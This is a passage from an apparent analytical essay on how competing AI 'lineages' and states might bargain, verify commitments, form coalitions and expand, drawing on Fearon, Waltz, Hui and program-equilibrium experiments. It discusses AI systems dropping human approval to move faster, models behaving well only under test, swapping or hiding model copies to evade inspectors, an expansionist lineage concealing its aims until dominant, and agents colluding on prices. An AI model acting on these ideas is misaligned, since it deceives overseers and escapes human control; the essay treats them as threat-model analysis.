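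Human supervision becomes a bigger handicap as the rest of the decision process speeds up. Ten minutes spent waiting for approval would have added about 0.1% to the six days that Kennedy's advisers deliberated during the Cuban missile crisis. For an AI system that reaches a decision in one minute, the same wait makes the process 11 times as long. A lineage that values human consent would face this delay in every fast-moving conflict, and one that doesn't could avoid it.

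Stopping an AI system can be much quicker than approving its actions. OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. An agent that writes 35 tokens per second would produce about 1,200 more tokens in that time, and 10,000 agents would produce about 12 million. A person or an automatic monitor must also notice the problem before giving the order, and halting the output does not undo what the agents have already done.

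### Factories, power stations and experiments

The most common objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that construction and experiments take time, however fast AI systems think. TSMC began building its first chip factory in Arizona in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024. Power stations often take longer. Experiments can be slow too, since a crop needs a season to grow and a new engine has to run for thousands of hours before anyone knows how it wears.

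Suppose a weapons programme takes four years, with one year for design and three for building and testing. If AI makes the design work a hundred times faster, the programme still takes three years and about four days, which is only about a quarter less time.

These limits aren't fixed. Good simulations could replace some tests, and robots could work around the clock and build more robots. Some living things also grow much faster. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double in about two days in good conditions, but it needs little more than water, sunlight and a few nutrients. A chip factory needs machines and materials from hundreds of suppliers. The growth rates of 50% and 100% in the earlier example therefore seem unlikely for a whole economy until AI systems can build most of what they need without waiting for people.

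Defenders would speed up too. If growth, diplomacy and weapons production all became 50 times faster, the contest would play out as before in a fiftieth of the time. In the example of two equal powers, the gap in growth rates rises from 1 percentage point to 50, so an alliance that used to take four years would have to form in about a month to be as timely. AI negotiators might manage that, but human legislatures would struggle. The United States Senate took three and a half months to approve the NATO treaty after it was signed in 1949, even though most senators already supported it.

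A defender is in most danger when AI speeds up the attack but not the defence. An attacker might take over a rival's data centres in an afternoon by exploiting flaws in their software, while the rival would need years to build replacements. The defender would be safer if the attacker first had to build thousands of missiles, because construction would be slow and the defender could see the factories going up and begin to prepare.

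A restrained power could also keep up by letting its AI systems respond without human approval. It might survive, but it would give up part of its restraint, like the tribe in Schmookler's parable that survives by copying the aggressor.

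## Commitments that others can verify

A restrained power would not have to copy an aggressor if each could trust the other to keep a bargain. States have often struggled to establish that trust. Their rulers have sworn oaths, married their children to one another and exchanged hostages. After Rome defeated Philip V of Macedon in 197 BC, he had to send his son Demetrius to Rome as a hostage. An AI lineage could not offer this kind of guarantee, because its owner could replace a copy held hostage. But its rivals might be able to inspect the program that determines how it will act, which was impossible with a human ruler.

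### Why rational states go to war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight even though war is so costly. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a province worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Each expects to get 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40, such as an even split. Fearon shows that such a bargain exists under broad conditions, including when one side is much stronger. Wanting more land is therefore not enough to explain a war, since a strong state could demand the land and avoid the cost of fighting.

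Fearon's first explanation is private information. If each state is sure it would win, neither will accept less than 90, and they cannot both have that. They could correct the mistake by telling each other what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew Russia had a reason to bluff. In 1904, Japan had good evidence that its army was better than Russia believed. Announcing this would not have convinced the Russians, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

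His second explanation is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some bargain to war but at least one would later have a reason to break it. Fearon compares one version to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose whichever state attacks first has a 70% chance of winning the province. Each then expects 60 from a surprise attack, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused wars by itself, but it leaves less room for a bargain.

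Powell (2006) argues that when a dispute seems impossible to settle because nobody can divide the prize, the real obstacle is again a commitment problem. Two claimants to a throne could draw lots instead of fighting, but the loser might then start the war anyway.

### A declining power's choice

The most important version of the commitment problem for AI involves a shift in power. Suppose two powers dispute a prize worth 100 in each of two periods. Each side loses 10 if they fight, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. The declining power has a 70% chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 10% chance in the second.

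If the declining power attacks now, it can expect 70% of 200, minus 10, which is 130. If it waits, it can get at most 100 in the first period. In the second period, the rising power could expect 80 from a war, so it will not give up more than 20. The declining power therefore gets at most 120 by waiting, so it attacks.

| | Declining power | Rising power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 130 | 50 | 180 |
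| Peace without a binding promise, on the best terms for the declining power | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Peace with a binding promise of 35 in the second period | 135 | 65 | 200 |

Both powers would be better off if the rising one could bind itself to hand over 35 in the second period. But both know from the start that by then it would be strong enough to keep the money, so they can end up at war even if they understand each other perfectly. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war of this sort.

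A smaller shift in power would be less dangerous. As long as the declining power's chance of winning fell no lower than 40%, it would have no reason to attack, even if the rising power could dictate terms in the second period. Fast growth makes large shifts more likely, and AI lineages might grow very fast. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's theory to conflict between humans and AI systems, and proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities partly for this reason. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same theory to states, and argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war shortly before one state builds superintelligence.

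Fearon mentions two other solutions. The rising power could give away some of the sources of its new strength, as European states sometimes did when they let rivals make matching gains in territory. Or the declining power could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms. In the example, threatening an ordinary war would not be enough, because the rising power would still refuse to give up more than 20. The declining power would have to threaten a war that inflicted losses of more than 20 on its rival, instead of 10.

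### Programs that read each other

Much of the theory of how AI systems might bind themselves uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players who choose independently both defect and get 0.

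In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered what happens if each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who switched to any other program would get at most 0, because the other player's program would defect, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Howard had studied conditional commitments as early as 1971, but in that version only one player at a time could make its choice depend on the other's.

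*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that requiring identical code makes cooperation fragile. A single extra space in one program would end it, and rival lineages would be very unlikely to write the same program anyway. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a more flexible program, which defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it.

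Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove the statement "if X is provable, then X is true", then it can also prove X. Let X be the claim that the program cooperates with its copy. The system can prove the required statement from the program's code, because if X had a proof, the program would find it and cooperate, which would make X true. By Löb's theorem, X therefore has a proof. The program finds it and cooperates, as long as it searches through long enough proofs.

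Alternatively, each program can simulate the other to see what it would do, but if both do this, the chain of simulations might never end. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that occasionally cooperates without simulating the other. If it does this 5% of the time, the chain ends after about 20 steps on average.

Critch, Dennis and Russell also argue that such bargains need less extra openness than they seem to. Players must already know a lot about how the others will decide to settle on an ordinary equilibrium in a one-time game. They could often use the same knowledge to show one another their commitments and get a better result.

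### Experiments with language models

Early attempts to put this into practice went badly. In a 2013 tournament, programs received their opponents' code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) recounts this history and instead has players write their strategies in ordinary English for a language model to carry out.

Language models have made it much easier to analyse an opponent's code too. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with gibberish.

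Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play against one another, and let each copy read its opponent's previous program before writing its next. They told some copies only to maximise their score, told others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and allowed a third group to deceive whenever it helped. The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents. They then used the average scores to model a population in which more successful types become more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative type or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the pure score-maximisers always took over. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a simple rule, copying the opponent's last move, works well there.

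In Glass's game, one player has 60 to divide. It reads the other player's strategy, then either splits the 60 equally or keeps it all. A player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. Nine strategies all played one another. The winner, which shared with exactly those players that would share with it, scored 59.1. A strategy that always shared scored 48.1, and one that always kept everything came last with 40.4.

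Glass's results also show how much a player that always shares depends on its neighbours. One successful strategy punished anyone who shared with exploiters, including players that always shared. Another protected those players by treating everyone as they would treat a player that always shared. Under strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting populations ended with the always-sharing strategy almost extinct, and the rest ended with it protected. The survival of a restrained AI lineage that never retaliated could similarly depend on how the lineages around it treated it, even if they were all cooperative.

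Players in Glass's game could not cheat, because the language model carried out each strategy from the same text that everyone had read. Real rivals would have to check for themselves that the strategy each side disclosed was the one it was following.

### Inspectors and enforcers

States have already verified some commitments about weapons they can count. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But inspectors also learn secrets, which is one reason states keep them out.

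AI inspectors might reduce this problem. Two rivals could train an inspector together, and each could run a copy inside the other's data centres. Each copy could examine everything, report only whether it had found a violation, and then be erased, whereas a human inspector would remember what she had seen. An AI inspector could have helped Japan in 1904 by confirming that its army was strong without revealing how it planned to fight.

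Forethought goes further and suggests that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise between them, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. In the two-period example, the rising power might get 100 instead of 65 in the second period by breaking its promise, so the enforcer would have to be able to inflict a loss of more than 35. It would also have to grow stronger as the rising power did. An enforcer this strong would be a great power itself, and both sides would be at its mercy if they had made a mistake in training it.

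### What an inspector could miss

The programs in these experiments are short, but a large AI model can consist of a trillion numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what it would do in a crisis. Goldstein expects this to make misjudgments more likely in a conflict between humans and AI systems. AI systems would also find it harder to judge one another. Rivals could test a model instead, but it might recognise the tests and behave well only during them.

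A lineage could partly avoid this problem by having a simple device outside the model enforce its promise. For example, a short program could control the launch codes for its missiles and release them only if sensors detected an attack. Rivals would then need to understand the program, the sensors and the locks, but not the model's values. This works better for promises about weapons than for a promise to treat a weaker neighbour fairly.

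Even a readable program is useless as a commitment if its owner can run a different one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, the players do no better than if they could not read each other's programs. An inspector can easily confirm that two files are identical, but also has to know which file the chips are running.

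But inspection does not have to be perfect. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program that got only partial information about their opponents. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about an opponent's identity that the information removed. When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure that the opponent was one they would cooperate with, every population ended in mutual defection at 47% transparency and in full cooperation at 48%. Programs that needed to be only 50% sure could cooperate at 14%, while those that had to be certain needed complete transparency. The sharp threshold depends partly on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, but high transparency still led to cooperation under the opposite assumption. These were simple programs in a simple game, so we can learn little from the percentages about how much inspection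 a real treaty would need.

Hidden copies are a harder problem. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Hiding an AI model would take only a disk drive. If a treaty required a lineage to delete a dangerous model, inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy, and one surviving copy could be back in use within hours. Running many copies in secret would be much harder. At roughly 600 watts per agent, a million agents would need about 600 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. Inspectors might therefore do better to look for chips and electricity use than for files, but this would not stop a few hidden copies from breaking into other people's computers.

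A promise also has to hold after an upgrade. If a lineage replaces its model every six months, a rival that has checked the current model knows little about the next. A lasting commitment would have to restrict what the owner can change, or give the rival a right to inspect each successor before it takes over. A lineage that agreed to either condition might fall behind one that did not. Inspections would also give its rivals regular chances to look for flaws they could exploit in a war.

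### Whether commitments favour expansion

If these obstacles prove manageable, verifiable promises would prevent some wars and let restrained powers spend less on weapons. Fewer lineages would then face the choice in Schmookler's parable between being conquered and becoming like the conqueror. But the terms of a bargain would still depend on who would win a war. A power that has built the largest army can get more of the prize without fighting, so wanting military strength can still be an advantage in peacetime.

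A treaty would have to limit that strength directly, and competition might then move to whatever the treaty left out. In 1922, the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships and the size of their cruisers, but not the number of cruisers. They then built cruisers up to the maximum size. Lineages that agreed to limit their chips might similarly compete over software or energy.

Verification would also remove an advantage of honest agents. Without it, a lineage that hates breaking promises can gain a reputation that others find hard to fake. If machines can enforce anyone's promises, a ruthless lineage becomes an equally safe partner for any deal it signs. Restrained lineages would gain the ability to prove that they are not planning an attack, but they would also have to prove that they would fight back, because otherwise the same openness would reveal them as easy targets.

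Expansionists could use binding commitments to make threats. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* mentions a distinction between deterrent threats, which are meant to prevent an action, and compellent threats, which are meant to force one. If the two equal states in the earlier example split the province evenly, and one then irreversibly binds itself to attack unless it gets 59, the other does better to accept 41 than to fight for an expected 40. If the damage from war were 30 to each side instead of 10, the same threat could win as much as 79, so binding threats gain the most when war is most destructive.

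The victim could protect itself by committing first to refuse any such demand. An aggressor that could read this commitment would have no reason to make the threat. But if both sides bind themselves before reading each other's commitments, they get the war neither wanted. Such a contest would favour lineages that commit quickly and care little about the damage, and would disadvantage a lineage that needs human approval for major decisions.

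Commitments can also help conquerors work together. In 1912, Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro attacked the Ottoman Empire and took most of its remaining land in Europe. They disagreed over how to divide it, and in 1913 Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece. A machine that could enforce their agreement about dividing the land would have prevented the second war, but it would also have made the first one more attractive. Better promises also wouldn't do much about locust-like values, because an agent that only wants to burn resources has little to gain from a deal to conserve them.

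Even a commitment to behave well can select against good values. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who play the Prisoner's Dilemma through AI agents. Some are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if the other person does. Nobody can see anyone else's type. Each person chooses between a "moral" AI that can only cooperate and one that can cooperate or defect, and everybody can see this choice.

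In Ao and Wu's illustration, mutual cooperation gives each person 3 and mutual defection gives each person 1. A defector facing a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose 30% of people are conditional cooperators. Without AI, they are too rare to trust strangers, so everyone defects and gets 1. With AI, about 53% of them choose the moral version of the AI, because other conditional cooperators will respond by cooperating. Selfish people also see this commitment and exploit it, so they now average 1.64, while conditional cooperators average about 1.10.

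Everyone is better off on average than before, but selfish people gain more and so become more common. The share of conditional cooperators falls until it reaches a sixth of the population, at which point nobody uses the moral AI any more. If people could see each other's choice of AI only half the time, that share would fall only to a third if it started above that level, and would not fall at all if it started at 30%. A more visible commitment can therefore leave fewer people holding the values behind it.

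The model is about people's preferences, but a similar process could occur among AI lineages. A lineage that irrevocably promised peace to everyone would lose ground to neighbours that had promised nothing. Like the always-sharing strategy in Glass's game, the moral AI in the model cooperates even with people who exploit it. When Ao and Wu let people refuse to deal with anyone who has not chosen the moral AI, one possible result is that everybody chooses it, both types earn 3, and the selection stops. In other results, selfish people still do better. Restrained lineages would therefore be safer making promises that apply only to rivals that have bound themselves too, and they would need a way to verify that those rivals had done so.

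## Coalitions against the strongest power

Restrained powers that promise one another peace can also promise to fight anyone who attacks one of them. Historical states often defended themselves this way, even though nobody could enforce their agreements. Some political scientists think this response is so reliable that any state close to dominating the others will end up facing all of them. If AI systems responded the same way, an expansionist lineage would benefit less from expanding, because each gain would bring it more enemies.

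### Waltz's theory of balancing

Kenneth Waltz published the best-known version of this theory in 1979. He assumed only that states have no government above them and that they want to survive. A state that becomes much stronger than the rest could threaten any of them, so the others respond by building up their own economies and armies, which Waltz called internal balancing, or by forming alliances, which he called external balancing. They also tend to copy whatever made the strongest state successful. A state that can choose between two coalitions should join the weaker one, because the stronger one might turn on it after winning.

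In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz cites other states' reactions to Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler as examples of balancing. He expects states to balance against the United States too, even if it behaves with restraint, because they will worry about what it might do later. But he admits that the theory cannot predict when a lost balance will return, which is a serious gap if the strongest power could finish its conquests before then.

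### Why threatened states fail to unite

Suppose one power has a strength of 40 and four others have 15 each. The four together outweigh it by 60 to 40. Any three would still outweigh it, by 45 to 40, so each is tempted to free ride by staying out and letting the others fight. If two of them do this, the remaining two have a combined strength of only 30 and are too weak.

If a state would lose 10 units by fighting and 50 by being conquered, it gains from joining a coalition only if its army raises the coalition's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. One of four large states might make that much difference, but one of forty small states almost never would, even if the forty had the same combined strength as the four.

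Joining the stronger side, which political scientists call bandwagoning, hurts the coalition even more. If one of the four joins the leader, the coalition's advantage of 20 becomes a deficit of 10. Some states do this out of fear and others for a share of the spoils. Italy declared war on France in June 1940, a week before France asked for an armistice. Threatened states also try appeasement, as Britain and France did in 1938 when they agreed to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

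Even states willing to fight may pick the wrong enemy. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth point out in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007) that several powers may want to dominate at once, so a coalition that defeats one may clear the way for another. A state may also side with a strong but distant power against a slightly weaker neighbour, because the neighbour can reach it sooner.

### Eight studies from outside modern Europe

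Waltz's theory originated in modern Europe, and most of the evidence for it came from there too. Kaufman, Little, Wohlforth and six other scholars tested it elsewhere and published their results in the book and in an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007). Their eight case studies span more than 2,000 years and cover Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities' struggle with Persia, the rise of Rome (in two studies), India up to 232 BC, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

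They counted an alliance as balancing only if it aimed to stop a state that might dominate the whole system. They counted helping such a state against a local rival as bandwagoning. They classed a system as mainly hierarchical if one polity dominated most of it, so Rome's system qualified even though Parthia remained independent.

Kaufman and colleagues report that their cases ended in domination "over and over again". Coalitions sometimes formed, as they did against Persia and in China, but the results contradict any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance.

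The studies' end dates make domination look somewhat more final than it was. The Indian study ends with the death of Ashoka, whose empire broke up within half a century, and the Chinese study ends 15 years before the ruling dynasty fell. But the Han dynasty soon rebuilt the Chinese empire, so the balance among many states did not return in China.

Europe fits Waltz's theory less well than his examples suggest. The historian Paul Schroeder argued in 1994 that most European states had not balanced. Critics who replied in *Correspondence* (1995) found several errors in his reasoning but still considered his evidence important. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books and concluded that balance is not the normal condition of international politics. Nexon thinks a weaker version of the theory might survive, in which states face the pressures Waltz described but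 need not end up in balance. On that version, AI systems would have reasons to unite against the strongest of them but might still fail.

### How Qin conquered its rivals

Victoria Hui, who wrote the study of China, had already compared China with Europe in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004). Both regions had many rival states and the same two checks on conquest: threatened states could form coalitions, and expansion became harder as it went on. Yet China had only one state by 221 BC, while Europe still had many in 1815, after more than three centuries of rivalry.

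For about three centuries, the Chinese states behaved much as Waltz would expect. An alliance led by Qi stopped the expansion of Chu in 656 BC, and Jin stopped it again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 but overreached, and its neighbour Yue conquered Wu in 473. Wei then became the strongest state and attacked two of its neighbours, but Qi intervened and defeated it both times.

Qin was a fairly weak western state during this period. From 356 BC, it carried out reforms that other states had tried less thoroughly. It appointed officials by merit instead of birth and extended its administration down to individual households. It gave land to all registered men, taxed most of what they produced beyond subsistence, and conscripted them. Soldiers could earn land and honours for victories, and faced torture or death for desertion.

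Before the reforms, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of those 51. Its victims responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat Qin but didn't stop its rise.

The six other major states were often busy fighting each other, and 27 of the 95 wars were among them. They also had trouble seeing which power was most dangerous, because Qi was stronger than Qin until about 288 BC. Qin became plainly the greatest threat only after an alliance crushed Qi in 284. Even so, when Qin wanted to invade Chu in 279, Zhao agreed to a peace that protected Qin's rear. Zhao had built up a strong cavalry by then, but had used it to take land from weaker neighbours.

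Qin also worked to divide its enemies. In 312 BC, it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon his alliance with Qi. He accepted, but Qin gave him only six *li*. The furious king attacked Qin without Qi's help and lost badly. Another time, a Qin general invited Wei's commander to peace talks and captured him. Qin also killed many defeated soldiers so that their states could not recover.

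By 257 BC, Qin held about half of the territory, and according to Hui, the other six states combined could no longer match it. Ten years later, an alliance under a single commander still pushed Qin back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the commander wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered the six states one at a time.

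### Why nobody did the same in Europe

European rulers also tried to divide their enemies, but Hui argues that they were worse than Qin at building strong states. France and the Habsburgs, the first powers to seek domination, hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices. These measures produced armies quickly but left the rulers close to bankruptcy, with soldiers who might mutiny and officials who kept much of the revenue. Hui describes their rivalry as a balance of weaknesses. European armies also did not slaughter defeated European troops on anything like Qin's scale.

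The French Revolution removed many of these weaknesses. France introduced universal conscription, reformed its taxes and promoted talented officers, and Napoleon came close to dominating the continent. But these changes were so sudden and radical that they alarmed the rest of Europe, whereas Qin's reforms had seemed familiar. Napoleon also relied on allies, who supplied half of the roughly 600,000 men he led into Russia in 1812. Qin reportedly raised an army of the same size from its own population to attack Chu. Prussia and Austria survived their defeats, rebuilt their armies and turned on Napoleon, with the help of British money.

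Hui considers other explanations too. China had mountains and large rivers that should have protected its states, as Europe's geography is supposed to have done. Its states shared a culture, but so did the states of Christian Europe. These replies show that the usual alternatives are incomplete, but two cases are too few to determine how much each of Qin's methods contributed. The counts of wars are good evidence that coalitions were rare and usually failed. Hui's view that Qin would probably have failed without its ruthless tactics is more speculative.

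An AI power that could fill its armies and offices with its own copies could resemble Qin more than Napoleon in not needing allies who might desert it.

### Would AI systems have enough warning?

Nobody has seen independent AI powers form a coalition against a stronger one, so any claim about whether such a coalition would succeed is an inference. The best-supported inference is that it could have little time to form. Qin's neighbours had 72 years between its first reforms and the defeat of Qi, and another 27 before it held half the territory. Computing power has been growing so fast that an AI lineage that grew faster than its rivals could make a comparable rise in a few years.

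Rivals might also misjudge an AI lineage's strength, because much of it depends on software that outsiders cannot see. Suppose a lineage owns 20% of the world's chips and secretly develops a model that gets five times as much useful work out of each chip as anyone else's. Its chips then do 25% more useful work than all its rivals' chips combined, but anyone who only counted chips would still think it was too weak to dominate. Such a large secret lead may be unlikely, but a smaller one could still make rivals wait too long to unite against it.

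AI analysts might notice a threat sooner than ancient kings did. They could study a rival's electricity use, purchases and behaviour without losing focus or needing to please a superior. Such monitoring would help least against an AI lineage that improved its software in ways outsiders couldn't observe.

### Free riding under binding promises

If AI systems could make binding commitments that others could check, they could solve part of the free-rider problem. In the example with four threatened states, each could commit to fight only if the other three made the same commitment. A state that refused would dissolve the coalition and face a loss of 50 from conquest, so it would do better to join and lose 10.

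Because three states are enough to win, the other three will want to fight even if one refuses, and a state that expects this will refuse. The commitment therefore has to prevent the three from fighting without the fourth, even when fighting would save them. A milder solution would be to make the free rider pay compensation after the war.

Conditional cooperation can work in simple games between programs that read one another's code, but those experiments don't show that it would hold among great powers in a war. AI agents can also coordinate without formal commitments. Anthropic's competing seller agents did so when they agreed on minimum prices, though they were uniting against customers, who couldn't fight back.

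Binding promises would also make bribes more reliable. Qin's trick worked only once on the king of Chu because Qin didn't deliver what it had promised. If a machine had enforced the deal, the king would have received his 600 *li* of land, and his alliance with Qi would still have ended. An expansionist AI power could bribe coalition members one after another and keep its promises to them, if each cared more about its own reward than about who would be next. To prevent this, the coalition would need commitments that its members could not abandon in exchange for a reward.

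### Copied and stolen technology

Waltz expected states to copy the strongest power's methods, but Qin's rivals had trouble doing so. By the time they recognised the danger, most had already lost too much land and too many soldiers. Kaufman and colleagues add that reforms usually hurt powerful people inside a state, who then resist them. For example, a nobleman would lose his office if his king started appointing officials by merit.

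An AI lineage could catch up much faster by stealing the leader's model weights. If rivals obtained the model that made the leader's chips five times as productive, and could run it equally well, the leader's share of useful computing would fall from 56% back to 20%. Publishing the weights would have a similar effect and could also bring in new competitors, much as Russia and the United States repeatedly entered European conflicts from the edges to oppose a power dominating the centre.

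Models are easy to copy, but a leader can guard its weights, and a stolen model becomes outdated when the leader trains its next one. Stealing a model also doesn't give the thief more chips, so a lineage with 60% of the world's hardware would remain stronger than everyone else combined even if the others all ran its software.

A stolen model may also keep its maker's aims. A restrained coalition that defended itself with a model stolen from an expansionist could lose the war in a new way, if the copies sided with the original or began seeking territory for themselves. Retraining might not reliably remove these aims.

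### Nuclear weapons and small powers

A small power with nuclear weapons may not need a coalition, which removes the problem of free riding. Suppose an attacker would gain 100 from conquering it and lose 1,000 from retaliation. The attacker should expect a net loss if the chance of retaliation is above 10%. It should therefore hold back if it is 85% sure that it could destroy or block every missile, but not if it is 95% sure.

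No state has conquered a nuclear-armed state since 1945. This is evidence that nuclear weapons deter conquest, although it covers few countries and a short period. The weapons have been less effective at deterring smaller attacks. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when it almost certainly had nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 from Britain, which openly had them.

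Qin's early strategy of taking nearby territory piece by piece would be a good way around a nuclear deterrent. A small power might threaten nuclear war to prevent its destruction, but the threat would be hard to believe if only one data centre or island were at stake. An AI power with backups in many places might fear retaliation less than a human government would. AI might also help an attacker find hidden submarines or disrupt missile control systems, so nuclear deterrence could weaken as AI improves.

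### Stronger than anyone and stronger than everyone

In the keynote on competition among AI systems, Beren Millidge points out that a system can be much more powerful than any single rival and still be weaker than all its rivals combined. The leader in the earlier example, with 40% of total strength, is nearly three times as strong as any of its four rivals but weaker than the four together. Millidge expects politics among AI systems to take place under these conditions. If most systems had values compatible with human welfare, they would have strong reasons to unite against one that wanted to turn everything into paperclips.

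Millidge compares these coalitions with frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait loses its advantage as it spreads. This process helps many kinds of plankton coexist. Suppose an expansionist type grows 10% faster per generation than its rivals when it is rare, and loses two percentage points of that advantage for every ten points of share it gains. Its advantage disappears when its share reaches 50%, so both types survive. If it loses only half a point for every ten points of share, it still grows about 5% faster as its share nears 100%, and it takes over.

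The biological evidence is good, but the parallel with coalitions is flawed. A parasite that specialises in attacking a common species feeds itself by doing so, and does not have to share the food with parasites that did not attack it. Free riding is a problem for states because a state that fights the strongest power suffers the losses alone but shares the benefit with states that did not fight.

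Attacks on software are closer to the biological case. Identical copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so attackers would gain the most by targeting the most widely used model. Its lineage would therefore face the most attacks, even if no one formed an alliance against it.

Coalitions also stop working once one power has more than half of all usable strength, because even a perfect coalition of the others is then weaker, whereas parasites often do better as their host becomes more common. Smaller powers then have more reason to join the strongest power or submit to it, and its advantage can start growing again. Han and Wei had reached this stage when they began giving Qin land without a fight.

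Millidge suggests that AI systems might avoid quarrels within a coalition by merging into one agent with shared aims. This would end free riding among them, but the merged agent could become the new dominant power. Something similar happened in Greece after 478 BC, when Athens led an alliance against Persia. Athens forced members to stay when they tried to leave, and within a few decades the alliance had become an Athenian empire.

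### Which values provoke a coalition

In Waltz's theory, coalitions form against the strongest power regardless of its intentions. This kind of balancing would hold back a restrained AI lineage that had grown large by selling better products just as much as a conqueror of the same size. It would select against being the largest, and against expansionist values only to the extent that they make a lineage large.

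Stephen Walt proposed in 1987 that states form coalitions against the most threatening state rather than the strongest, and that they judge threats partly by what they believe about a rival's intentions. Coalitions of this kind would put expansionist AI lineages at a disadvantage if rivals could recognise which lineages were expansionist. A lineage that could prove its restraint might grow without provoking anyone. Western Europe tolerated American leadership after the Cold War, probably as much because of America's distance as its good intentions. A European diplomat quoted by Waltz said that Europeans would not have accepted such leadership from one of their own number.

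Whether a coalition holds also depends on the values of the weaker powers. Qin's rivals made poor allies because they were expansionist too and wanted one another's land. Restrained AI lineages would have fewer such quarrels, although some might prefer to stay out of every war, as Qi did after its defeat in 284 BC.

An expansionist lineage would be safest hiding its aims until it was stronger than everyone else combined. When Qin began its reforms, it said it wanted only to regain its former place among the great powers, which was fairly easy to believe at the time.

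## The rising cost of expansion

Even if no strong coalition opposes a conqueror, new territory may cost more than it is worth. The political scientist Robert Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, argues that a state expands until taking and holding another piece of territory would cost at least as much as it brings in. At first the state has an advantage over its neighbours, such as a better army, so it grows quickly. Later gains cost more and yield less, so growth slows and eventually stops.

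Gilpin doesn't expect the state to stay at that size for long. Rivals copy its weapons, its citizens want to spend more on themselves, and less is left to invest. The cost of keeping what it has therefore tends to rise faster than its income.

Suppose a capital sits in the middle of an evenly rich plain. Each province yields 10 a year, and holding it costs 1 for every 100 kilometres from the capital. Provinces more than 1,000 kilometres away lose money, so a ruler who stops expanding at 1,000 kilometres has the largest possible surplus. A ruler who expands to 1,500 kilometres has more than twice as much land but no surplus. If better roads halve the cost per kilometre, the best radius for the empire doubles and its best area quadruples.

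The "loss-of-strength gradient", a term from the economist Kenneth Boulding, is the rate at which a state's power falls with distance from home. According to Military Strategy Magazine, this means that two very unequal opponents can be equally strong at some place between them. For example, if states with home strengths of 100 and 60 have capitals 1,000 kilometres apart, and each loses 8 points of strength per 100 kilometres, they are equally strong 750 kilometres from the stronger state's capital. If each loses only 4 points, they are equal at the weaker state's capital. With any smaller loss, the weaker state is outmatched everywhere, even at home. Gilpin lists the thoroughbred horse, the sailing ship, the railway, the steamship and the internal-combustion engine as the inventions that did most to extend military power over distance.

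### Kennedy and the debts of Philip II

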